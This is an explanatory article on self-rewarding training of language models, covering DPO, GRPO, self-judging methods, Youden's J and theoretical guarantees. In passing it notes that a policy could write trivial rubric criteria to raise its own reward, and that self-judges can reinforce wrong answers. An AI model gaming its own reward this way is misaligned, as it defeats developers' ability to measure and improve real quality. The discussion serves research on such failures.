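# Training a language model on its own evaluations: errors in the labels, their effects and their remedies

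## How does a model's score of its own answer become a change in its weights?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, determine those probabilities. Developers first train the network to predict text, then adjust the weights further to make good answers more probable. The signal of which answers are good usually comes from people who compare answers, a second network that imitates those people, or an answer key. In self-rewarding training, the model instead grades several of its own answers to a prompt, and the training software then changes the weights to make answers with high grades more likely.

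Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, describe the procedure as a loop, which comes down to four steps:

1. The model generates K answers to a prompt x. In this role the model is the *policy*, a probability distribution π_θ(y | x) over possible responses y, where θ stands for the weights.
2. The same model, now with an instruction to grade, gives each answer a score r_θ(x, y). In this role it is the *self-judge*.
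3. The software turns the scores into training labels, for instance by marking one answer as better than another.
4. An optimiser changes θ to fit the labels, and the loop starts again with the changed model.

The policy π and the reward r both depend on the same weights θ, so an update that changes how the model answers can also change how it grades, unless the developers use a frozen copy of the old weights as the judge.

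In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran this loop on Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They first trained the model on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading, which they had checked against human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The average of the three grades became the answer's score, and no human judged the new answers. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a training pair, unless their scores tied. The first round gave 3,964 pairs, and the second, which used the updated model for both answering and grading, gave 6,942.

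Self-grading is attractive partly because it is cheap. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a label from a strong AI model at under a cent. Many developers use human comparisons to train a *reward model*, a separate network that predicts which answer people would prefer. Yuan and colleagues object that human ability may limit such a network, and that it cannot improve along with the policy because developers normally freeze it. Answer keys avoid both problems where they exist, but Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that every new task then needs its own key or test. Experts are expensive, and an open-ended question may have several good answers and no key. A model that grades itself needs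 only computation, and it can be small. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters served as its own judge, with results close to those from judges as large as Qwen3-30B.

Steps one and two produce text and numbers. The weights change only in step four, where most work on self-rewarding training uses one of two update rules.

### Learning from a pair: DPO

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, takes *preference pairs*: two answers to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build it on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. Each answer has a hidden reward r, and the gap between two rewards fixes the chance that one answer beats the other:

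$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero gives even odds, and a gap of 2 gives the better answer an 88% chance.

The usual way to use such rewards is to look for the policy with the highest expected reward minus a *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and subtracting β times that divergence keeps the policy close to a reference model π_ref, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The best policy for this objective has a known form: it multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that everything sums to one. Rafailov and colleagues turn that formula around and solve it for the reward. If ρ(y) stands for the probability of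 answer y under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is the *implicit reward*, β times the log of how much more probable an answer is now than under the reference model. No separate reward model is necessary, because the policy's own probabilities contain one. Write y_w for the chosen answer, y_l for the rejected one, and m for the margin between their implicit rewards:

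$$m = \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l), \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

Training lowers the loss L, which means raising m. The slope of the loss shows how hard each pair pulls:

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -\sigma(-m), \qquad \nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so m is 0 and the weight σ(−m) is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 if the policy comes to favour the chosen answer by a margin of 2, and rises to 0.88 if it favours the rejected answer by the same margin. The weight is therefore larger the more the policy's preference contradicts the label, whether or not the label is correct.

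This loss uses only the order of the two scores, so a 5 against a 0 produces the same label as a 3.3 against a 3.0. It also rewards only the gap between the two answers' probabilities. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further, and that the lost probability may go to responses outside the training data.

### Learning from a group: GRPO

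Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and repeats what earned reward. Older methods train an additional network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect for a prompt. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt instead; DeepSeekMath sampled 64 per question. The *advantage* of answer i in a group of G is

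$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \varepsilon}$$

where r_i is the answer's own reward, r̄ is the average reward of the group, s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In its plainest form, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write it, the update is then a policy-gradient step with learning rate η:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

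Moving the weights along the gradient of log π_θ(y_i | x) makes answer i more probable. Training moves them in that direction if the answer's advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. All the words in an answer share one advantage, so a correct step in a low-scoring answer becomes less probable along with the rest.

Working implementations also limit how far one batch can shift the policy, and usually add a KL penalty like the one behind DPO. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to give the policy more room to explore. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation. When every answer in a group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Yuan and colleagues' rule of discarding tied pairs has the same effect in DPO, so both methods need a judge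 that scores some answers higher than others.

### Four answers to one question

For example, the policy produces four responses to the question "What is 17 × 24?", whose correct answer is 408. Response A reaches 408 with full working, B gives only the number 408, C gives 398, and D gives 418. The same model then receives a grading prompt and estimates the probability that each response is correct. These probabilities are the self-scores.

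Suppose that these four are the only possible responses, that each starts with a probability of 25%, and that each has its own adjustable weight, called a logit (the probability is proportional to e raised to the logit). The scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.316, which gives the advantages below. For GRPO, the table shows one step with a learning rate of 1. For DPO, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form the pair "A beats D", and the table shows a step of similar size, which raises A's logit by 0.32 and lowers D's by the same amount.

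| Response | Self-score | GRPO advantage | Probability after GRPO | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 408, with working | 0.9 | +1.26 | 33% | 34% |
| B: 408, bare | 0.7 | +0.63 | 28% | 24% |
| C: 398 | 0.3 | −0.63 | 21% | 24% |
| D: 418 | 0.1 | −1.26 | 18% | 18% |

GRPO raises the combined share of the two correct responses from 50% to about 62%. DPO raises it less because the labeled pair doesn't include B or C. In a real network the responses share weights, so raising A's probability would probably also raise B's, since B ends in the same number. The training still pushes in the same directions as in the toy case.

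Now change a single score. The self-judge repeats D's arithmetic slip and gives 418 a score of 1.0 instead of 0.1.

| Response | Self-score | GRPO advantage | Probability after GRPO | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 408, with working | 0.9 | +0.65 | 29% | 24% |
| B: 408, bare | 0.7 | −0.09 | 24% | 24% |
| C: 398 | 0.3 | −1.59 | 16% | 18% |
| D: 418 | 1.0 | +1.03 | 31% | 34% |

The wrong answer 418 is now the most probable response under either rule. The error also affects responses other than D. Under GRPO, response B loses probability even though it is correct and its score has not changed, because the group average has risen to 0.725 and B is now below it. Under DPO, the pair becomes "D beats C", in which both answers are wrong, and the best response is no longer in the training data. Neither formula includes the correct answer, 408. *Checking the Checkers* makes the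 general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

### Measuring the judge

Describing such mistakes requires an *oracle*, a trusted standard to compare the judge with. Here it is the answer key; for essays or advice it may be a much stronger model. Count a response as accepted if its self-score is above 0.5. The *true-positive rate* is then the share of good responses that the judge accepts, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of bad responses that it accepts. Rad and colleagues combine the two into Youden's J, an older statistic for tests of any kind:

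$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

With the original scores the judge accepts both correct responses and neither wrong one, so J = 1 − 0 = 1, a perfect judge. With the error it still accepts A and B but also accepts D, one of the two wrong responses, and J falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it rejected B as well, J would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, no better than tossing a coin. A judge that accepted only C and D would have a J of −1, and following its verdicts would be worse than ignoring them. (Four responses serve for the arithmetic; a usable estimate needs many more.)

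J can differ sharply from the judge's rate of agreement with the oracle. Suppose that 90% of a policy's answers are correct and the judge accepts every answer. The judge agrees with the oracle 90% of the time, but its acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers are both 1, so J is 0. Its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong. A judge's J can also change over time. Rad and colleagues allow both error rates to vary, since the policy and the source of its rewards may change together. The theory of noisy updates covers how J affects the direction and speed of learning.

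The threshold of 0.5 also discarded information about how probable each verdict was. A *hard label* records a verdict, such as "correct" or "A beats D", as certain. A *soft label* keeps the probability. Yang and colleagues give both versions for a judge that answers 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The hard reward is 1 whenever the judge answers 1, while the soft reward is essentially the probability that the judge assigned to that answer. For pairs, the Bradley-Terry model can supply the probability. With the log-odds of the original self-scores as rewards, A beats D with probability 0.99 and A beats B with probability 0.79. Hard labels make the two verdicts look equally certain, although A and B are both correct. A *distributional label* keeps more information than a soft label, such as the judge's probability for every grade on a scale. GRPO can use fractional rewards directly, but the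 DPO loss above accepts only a winner and a loser.

Whether the software keeps hard or soft labels can determine whether training makes a bad answer more or less likely. Suppose the self-judge had given D's answer, 418, a score of 0.6. With hard rewards, the four scores become 1, 1, 0 and 1, and D receives an advantage of +0.58, the same as the two correct responses. With the soft scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, D is just below the average and receives an advantage of −0.12. Soft labels don't help if the judge gives the wrong answer a score of 1.0, because that score reflects no uncertainty.

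## In what ways can a model score its own answers?

In the arithmetic example, the model scored each response by estimating the probability that it was correct. Training software can also prompt the model to grade a response and read the grade from the reply, or skip the prompt and compute a score from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. These methods differ in how much extra computation they need and in their resolution, the number of different values a score can take. Resolution matters because a model trained with DPO or GRPO learns nothing from a set of answers with equal scores.

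### A written grade

Yuan and colleagues prompt the model with the user's question, one answer and five conditions worth a point each. An answer earns the first point if it is relevant and gives some information, the second if it covers a substantial part of the question, and the third if it answers the basic elements in a useful way. The fourth point requires a clear, well-organised answer written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth requires an expert answer that fits the question and includes nothing superfluous. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then gives the total.

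The wording of such a prompt can greatly affect how often the model agrees with human raters. Yuan and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice prompt, which described five levels of quality and had the model pick one. They gave both prompts to the same model, which had not been trained to grade. It put two answers in the same order as human raters 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt, and only 26.6% of the time with the multiple-choice prompt. They argue that adding up points helps because it lets the model split the judgement into smaller questions.

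The judge samples its words, so it may give the same answer a 3 one time and a 4 another. Averaging three judgements reduces this variation and allows 16 possible grades instead of six, but a prompt with four answers then needs 12 written judgements. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up to this work, samples seven answers per prompt and 11 judgements per answer. That makes 77 judgements per prompt, or up to 385,000 in a round of 5,000 prompts. In early experiments, using more than 11 judgements per answer did not bring the scores closer to human ratings.

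Without averaging, ties are common. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had language models grade answers on a scale from 1 to 9. The answers came from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known winner. When they took each model's most probable grade, the small model Llama-3.1-8B gave both answers the same grade in 35% of pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 17%. With a scale from 1 to 99, Llama's share of ties fell to 24% but GPT-4o's rose to 20%, so a finer scale doesn't reliably reduce ties.

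### A choice between two answers

A model can score its answers by comparing them in pairs, which requires no rating scale. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses such comparisons in its SELF-JUDGE method. The grading prompt contains a question and two answers, A and B, and the model replies with the letter of the better one. During training, the current policy writes two answers, the frozen starting model picks the better one, and the pair goes into the DPO loss. DPO already needs a frozen copy of the starting model as its reference, so using that copy as the judge takes no extra memory.

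The order of the answers can influence the verdict. Lee and colleagues therefore run each comparison twice, with the answers a and b in both orders, and average the probabilities of the corresponding letters:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{"A"} \mid a \text{ first}) + P(\text{"B"} \mid b \text{ first})\big]$$

Suppose the judge's probability that answer a is better is 0.8 when a comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The judge preferred the first answer both times, so two hard verdicts would cancel out and leave a tie. The average probability is 0.6, so a wins by a small margin.

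Comparing two answers in both orders takes two short calls to the model, but the number of calls grows quickly with larger groups. Comparing every pair among K answers takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 120 for 16 answers, or 240 calls if each pair appears in both orders. A knockout tournament finds the best answer in K − 1 comparisons, or 15 for the same group. Lee and colleagues use a tournament after training to select the best of several answers to a user's question. A tournament would be less useful for GRPO, which needs a reward for every answer in the group, because much of the order among the losers remains unknown.

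### The probability of a verdict

The simplest grading prompt asks whether an answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a baseline in which a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers this question. The reward is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for anything else. The software merges duplicate answers before judging, so identical answers always get the same reward.

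Having a judge accept or reject each answer takes one call per distinct answer, but answers often tie because there are only two possible rewards. If the judge accepts each answer with probability 0.5, independently of the others, all answers in a group of four receive the same verdict 12.5% of the time. With an acceptance probability of 0.9, this rises to 66%.

The same call also contains a finer score, in the probabilities of the tokens (words or parts of words) that the judge could have written as its verdict. The software can use the probability of "Yes" as a soft label, or average the grades on a scale, weighting each grade s by its probability:

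$$r(x,y) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{grading prompt}, x, y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r(x,y) = \sum_s s \, P(s \mid \text{grading prompt}, x, y)$$

*TrustJudge* (2025) explains that a judge's most probable grade can hide a difference between two answers. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 5 with probability 0.4, a 4 with probability 0.5 and a 3 with probability 0.1. It gives a second answer a 4 with probability 0.5, a 3 with probability 0.3 and a 2 with probability 0.2. The most probable grade is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.3 and 3.3. Averages also lose some information. A 3 with probability 1 has the same average as an even split between 1 and 5, and only a distributional label distinguishes them.

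Wang and colleagues found that the average grade or verdict was more accurate than the most probable one in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o's most probable grades for two answers tied, its average grades identified the better answer 72% of the time, which suggests that it had a real preference in many of these ties. However, these judges graded answers from existing collections, and a model may be less accurate when it grades its own.

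Writing an explanation before the grade can make the average less useful. Wang and colleagues found that it narrows the spread of probabilities, because it commits the model to one line of argument. When Llama-3.1-8B graded single answers on RewardBench, the average was 72.7% accurate with an explanation and 79.3% accurate without one. When the same model chose the better of two answers, an explanation raised accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%.

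The size of the probability may not mean much. Lee and colleagues argue that it measures confidence only if it has been calibrated, meaning that verdicts with a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. SELF-JUDGE therefore uses the probabilities only to decide which answer wins. When Lee and colleagues used them directly as rewards for reinforcement learning, the resulting policy was worse than one trained with an ordinary reward model.

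### The implicit reward

Small models often grade poorly when prompted. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, worked with models of about 7 billion parameters, and with prompted grading their performance fell in the first round of self-rewarding training. CREAM's judge instead uses the implicit reward from the derivation of DPO, with the initial model π_0 as the reference:

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

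CREAM leaves out the factor β, which doesn't affect the ranking. Each model computes the answer's probability in one pass. This is much faster than writing a judgement, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once but has to generate new ones one at a time. The score is continuous, so two different answers almost never tie.

Suppose one answer has a log-probability of −40 under the current model and −46 under the initial one, and another has −30 and −33. The first answer scores 6 and the second scores 3, although the current model is less likely to write the first. The implicit reward measures how much training has changed an answer's log-probability, so every answer scores zero if the two models are identical. In CREAM, the models already differ before the first self-rewarding round because the current model was trained on about 3,400 human-written examples.

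The implicit reward also selects, for each pair, the label that gives the current model the lower DPO loss, which is always the label that matches the model's existing preference. Training on that label can strengthen the preference but can't correct it. The preference is often wrong. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the self-rewarding models' ranking accuracy stayed at or below about 70%. CREAM adds a correction to the loss for unreliable labels.

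### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric divides the judgement into separate criteria, each with a yes-or-no answer. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations from OpenAI with criteria specific to each conversation. Each criterion i is worth p_i points, which can be negative for a fault. The policy checks every criterion in a separate call, and the score is

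$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ met}} p_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i > 0} p_i}, \quad \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1}$$

If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and −4 points, an answer that meets only the first and third gets a score of (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. A prompt in this data has 11 criteria on average, so scoring four answers requires about 44 judgements. In a preliminary run with a separate grader, computing rewards took 70–80% of each training step. Using the policy as its own grader shortened the steps by up to 30% on the same number of processors.

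People wrote the criteria in HealthBench, but a model can also write its own. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) gives prompts for comparing a pair of answers this way in two calls. In the first, the model lists criteria, each of which must refer to a task requirement or a likely failure. The list must not reveal a guess at the correct answer, because a wrong guess could become a criterion. In the second call, the model marks each answer as pass or fail on every criterion and names an overall winner.

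In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the policy writes a rubric before it answers and earns part of its reward for meeting that rubric. The paper acknowledges that the policy could then write trivial criteria. Criteria that every answer meets would also produce ties. A rubric with 11 equally weighted criteria allows 12 different scores, but two answers tie whenever they meet the same number of criteria.

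### Agreement and confidence

The remaining two methods need no grading prompt and no extra calls. The first rewards an answer for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same question. In the version that Yang and colleagues describe, the software extracts the final answer a_i from each response, takes the most common one, â, as the correct answer, and sets

$$r_i = 1 \text{ if } a_i = \hat{a}, \qquad r_i = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

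In the arithmetic example, 408 has two votes, while 398 and 418 have one each, so responses A and B receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. When all the responses agree, they receive the same reward, whether their answer is right or wrong. The method needs final answers that software can compare. For freer text, a variant called EMPO groups responses with similar meanings and rewards each response according to the size of its group.

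The second method rewards the model's *confidence* in an answer. The simplest measure is the log-probability of the whole answer, which *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses as the self-reward in a theoretical analysis. Another is *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's distribution over the next token is from the uniform distribution U, averaged over the T tokens of the answer:

$$r_{\text{log}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad r_{\text{cert}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

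Here y_t is token t and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before it. Both scores are continuous, so ties are rare. The log-probability reward ranks the answer with a log-probability of −30 above the one with −40, while the implicit reward ranks the two answers the other way round. Each additional token can only lower the sum, so the log-probability reward also tends to favour short answers. Yang and colleagues caution that a high probability doesn't make an answer correct.

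### When the judge changes

These methods also differ in which version of the model does the scoring. SELF-JUDGE and *Grad2Reward* use a frozen copy of the starting model, so the same answer is judged the same way throughout training. Yuan and colleagues, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* and CREAM update the judge each round, so one version of the model labels a whole batch of data and its trained successor labels the next. *J-Zero* (2026) also adapts its judge each iteration to suit the latest policy.

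Ye and colleagues use the current policy as the judge, so the judge changes at every step. They don't need a separate grading model, but a rising reward is harder to interpret because the judge has changed too. Agreement and confidence rewards usually work the same way. *EvoLM* (2026) trains the part that writes the rubrics alongside the policy but keeps the judge that applies them fixed. Zhu and colleagues started a frozen judge and a changing one from the same faulty labels and found that the choice between them can have large consequences.

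### Training the judge

Some methods train the model to judge as well as to answer. Yuan and colleagues generated grading examples with a model trained only to follow instructions, checked them against human rankings, and removed some of the many examples with a score of 4. Training on the rest raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Without this training, the model sometimes failed to follow the grading format and gave most answers a 4, so the same number of prompts produced only 541 usable pairs in the first round instead of 3,964.

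Lee and colleagues turn each human comparison into two training examples. The first trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. The second asks the model which answer is better and trains it to reply with the letter of the preferred one. A model trained on both kinds of example chose the same answer as people in 68.3% of test comparisons, compared with 66.5% for a model trained only on the second kind.

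Other methods train the model's judging skill without new human labels. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the model compares its own judgements of an answer, two at a time, and the best and worst judgements form a DPO pair. The method uses the answers whose grades varied most, and trains the judging skill in the first two of four rounds. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) constructs pairs of answers with a presumed winner. A model answers an instruction, then writes a good answer to a slightly different instruction. This second answer should be a poor answer to the original instruction. The judge samples 15 verdicts with reasoning on each pair and trains on one that picks the presumed winner. Five rounds of this raised the accuracy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct on RewardBench from 75.4% to 88.3%, although another model, Mixtral, had written the answers.

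*EvoLM* trains its rubric writer to produce rubrics whose scores accurately rank pairs of the policy's answers. CREAM does not train its judge separately, but every update to the policy changes the implicit reward. Ye and colleagues train the model only to answer, after finding in a preliminary run that this left its grading ability intact.

### The methods compared

In the table, K is the number of answers to a prompt and N the number of judgements of each answer.

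| Method | Information used | Extra model calls | Resolution and ties | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written grade | One answer and general criteria | K × N, each with written reasoning | 6 grades on a scale from 0 to 5, or 16 with three averaged; frequent ties without averaging | Open-ended instructions |
| Pairwise verdict | Two answers side by side | 2 per pair; K(K − 1) for all pairs in both orders | A winner; ties if the two orders disagree | Helpfulness and style, where an absolute grade is hard to define |
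| Verdict probability | One or two answers, and the judge's uncertainty | 1 short call per answer, or 2 per pair | Continuous; few ties | Questions of correctness; grades that would otherwise tie |
| Implicit reward | The answer's probability under the current and initial models | 2 readings per answer, no new text | Continuous; all answers tie if the models are identical | Small models that have already had some training |
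| Rubric | One or two answers and criteria for the specific task | Up to one per criterion and answer, plus one to write the criteria | Depends on the number and weight of criteria; ties if answers earn equal points | Long answers with several requirements, such as medical advice |
| Agreement | The final answers of the whole group | None | 2 values; all answers tie if the group is unanimous | Mathematics and other tasks with short final answers |
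| Confidence | The model's probabilities as it writes | None | Continuous; few ties | Tasks on which confident answers are usually correct |

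## Does training on self-assigned scores improve a model, and why should it?

A model that grades its own answers uses the same weights to answer and to grade, and no new facts enter from outside, so it's puzzling that training on those grades could improve it. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) relates this puzzle to the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing a signal can't add information about its source. If nothing in a model's weights bears on a question, grading its own guesses won't supply the answer. Researchers nevertheless report gains, and a common explanation is that models contain knowledge that doesn't reliably show up in any single answer. On this view, self-training uses computation to make existing knowledge easier to reach.

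### When judging is easier than answering

A person who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished grid by looking for repeated numbers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this idea into a quantity, the *generation-verification gap*. Let Q(π) be the average true quality of a policy's answers, and let w be a rule that turns the judge's score into a weight, such as 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Reweighting the policy's answers gives a new distribution π_w, and the gap is the resulting gain in quality:

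$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, w\big(r(x,y)\big), \qquad \text{gap} = Q(\pi_w) - Q(\pi)$$

With a threshold, π_w is the policy without the answers the judge rejects. The definition involves no training, so it separates the value of the judge's verdicts from any other effects of changing the model's weights.

For right-or-wrong questions, the gap follows from Youden's J. On a single prompt, let p be the share of the policy's answers that are correct and a the share that the judge accepts. A little algebra gives

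$$\text{gap} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,J}{a}$$

In the arithmetic example, half of the answers to 17 × 24 were correct. The accurate judge had a J of 1 and accepted half of the answers, so the gap is 0.25 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.5, and filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. The judge that also accepted 418 had a J of 0.5 and accepted three quarters of the answers, so the gap is 0.17, and filtering raises accuracy only to 67%. Filtering doesn't change accuracy if the judge has a J of zero, or if the answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong.

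Training then has to move the policy towards π_w. If the trained model falls short of π_w by at most ε in quality, Song and colleagues' framework gives

$$Q(\pi_{\text{new}}) - Q(\pi) \ge \text{gap} - \varepsilon$$

Self-training should work when the policy's answers vary in quality, the judge scores better answers above worse ones, and the update makes the policy imitate the selected answers faithfully.

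Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which have learned only to predict text, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. On GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics), small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B, as well as Llama-2 7B, had a gap of zero or less with nearly every grading method, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models did better, and when models wrote out their reasoning before giving a grade from 1 to 10, the gap as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with pretraining computation.

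The gain from filtering depends on the task as much as on the model's size. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and filtering by its own verdicts changed this by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model which hasn't learned a fact can't recognise it either. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the share that Qwen-2 72B solved from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing. Although checking a grid is easy in the sense of complexity theory, a model still has to be able to do it for filtering to help.

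### From many samples to one

Sampling 128 answers to every user's question and discarding the bad ones takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues analyse self-training as a way to do this computation once, during training. In this process, which they call *sharpening*, training moves probability towards the answers with the highest self-reward, until a single sample is about as good as the best of many.

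Huang and colleagues' theory uses the simplest self-reward, the log-probability of the whole answer under the starting model. A model can compute this for a given answer in one pass, but finding the most probable answer is hard because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. After "Yes" it has two equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.3. After "No" it chooses one continuation 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 0.36. *Greedy decoding*, which picks the most probable token at each step, starts with "Yes" and misses the most probable answer. Huang and colleagues show that greedy decoding is certain to find the top answer once that answer's probability exceeds one half, so sharpening can be useful without moving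 all the probability onto that answer.

How much sampling this takes depends on how often the starting model π₀ already produces its top answer y*(x). The theory summarises this in a coverage coefficient, an average over prompts:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If the top answer has a probability of 5% on every prompt, C is 20, and a batch of 50 samples contains that answer 92% of the time. If the probability is 0.01%, C is 10,000 and the batch contains it only 0.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the starting model and reads the samples' probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. Training on the best of N samples comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual answers can need fewer samples for some classes of model, because what it learns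 about one answer carries over to others.

The theory assumes that the most probable answer is worth finding. Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing 50 answers per question from several small models and keeping the most probable one. The selected answers were more accurate than ordinary samples for every combination of model and task, and correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones. Compared with greedy decoding, the results were mixed. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples rose, either because the model was weak at the task or because the most probable answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

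They then trained two models on their own most probable answers. After training, a single sample from Phi-3.5-Mini was 19% more accurate on MATH, in relative terms, than the original model's greedy answer. The gain was 12% on a set of logic questions but only 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, with a standard deviation of more than 5 percentage points. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they somewhat overstate the gains. They still show that training can build the benefit of choosing among many samples into the weights. The experiments did not include written self-judgements, although the definition of sharpening allows a judge's grade in place of the log-probability.

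### A guarantee for repeated rounds

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends this analysis to several rounds, each starting from the model that the last one produced. Its self-reward is again the log-probability, now under the current model π_t. It bounds F, the share of prompts on which the final model, after T rounds with n examples each, still gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

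$$F \lesssim \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1 + (nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here κ₀ is the coverage coefficient of the initial model. The constants c and γ come from the result's three main assumptions:

- The class of models under consideration contains the ideal solution of each update.
- On every prompt and in every round, the model gives its favourite answer a probability of at least c, which is above zero.
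- The favourite answer always leads the runner-up by a log-probability margin of at least γ.

The paper interprets B_T as the effect of a poor start, and this effect shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A single update, by contrast, fails in hard cases on a share of prompts of order √(κ₀/n) or more. The paper concludes that a badly initialised model recovers because the updates are repeated.

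That conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. The constant c covers the initial model too, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, and B_T is never larger than A. The bound after one round is therefore at most twice the bound after a thousand rounds. The constant c can also be very small for long answers. If a model's top token never has a probability above 0.9, a 100-token answer has a probability below 0.003%, and A is above 190.

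A more basic limitation is that the bound does not include true quality. With log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal update raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. When β = 1, each round squares the probabilities before rescaling, so three answers that start at 40%, 35% and 25% reach 73%, 25% and 2% after three rounds. Accuracy has risen from 40% to 73% if the first answer is correct. If the second is correct, accuracy has fallen from 35% to 25% and the model has become more confident in a wrong answer. Both outcomes count as success under the theorem. It explains why a model concentrates probability on the answers it already favours, but experiments are needed to show whether those answers are good.

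### Gains in following instructions

The experiments that made self-rewarding popular used written grades. Yuan and colleagues tested their Llama 2 70B models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The model trained only on the human-written examples won 9.9% of these comparisons. One round of self-rewarding raised this to 15.4%, and a second to 20.4%. (The paper counts three iterations because it includes the initial training.) In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, again judged by GPT-4, the model from the first round beat its predecessor 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7% of the time. The improvement required preference pairs, since performance did not improve when the researchers added only the model's highest-scoring answers as examples to imitate.

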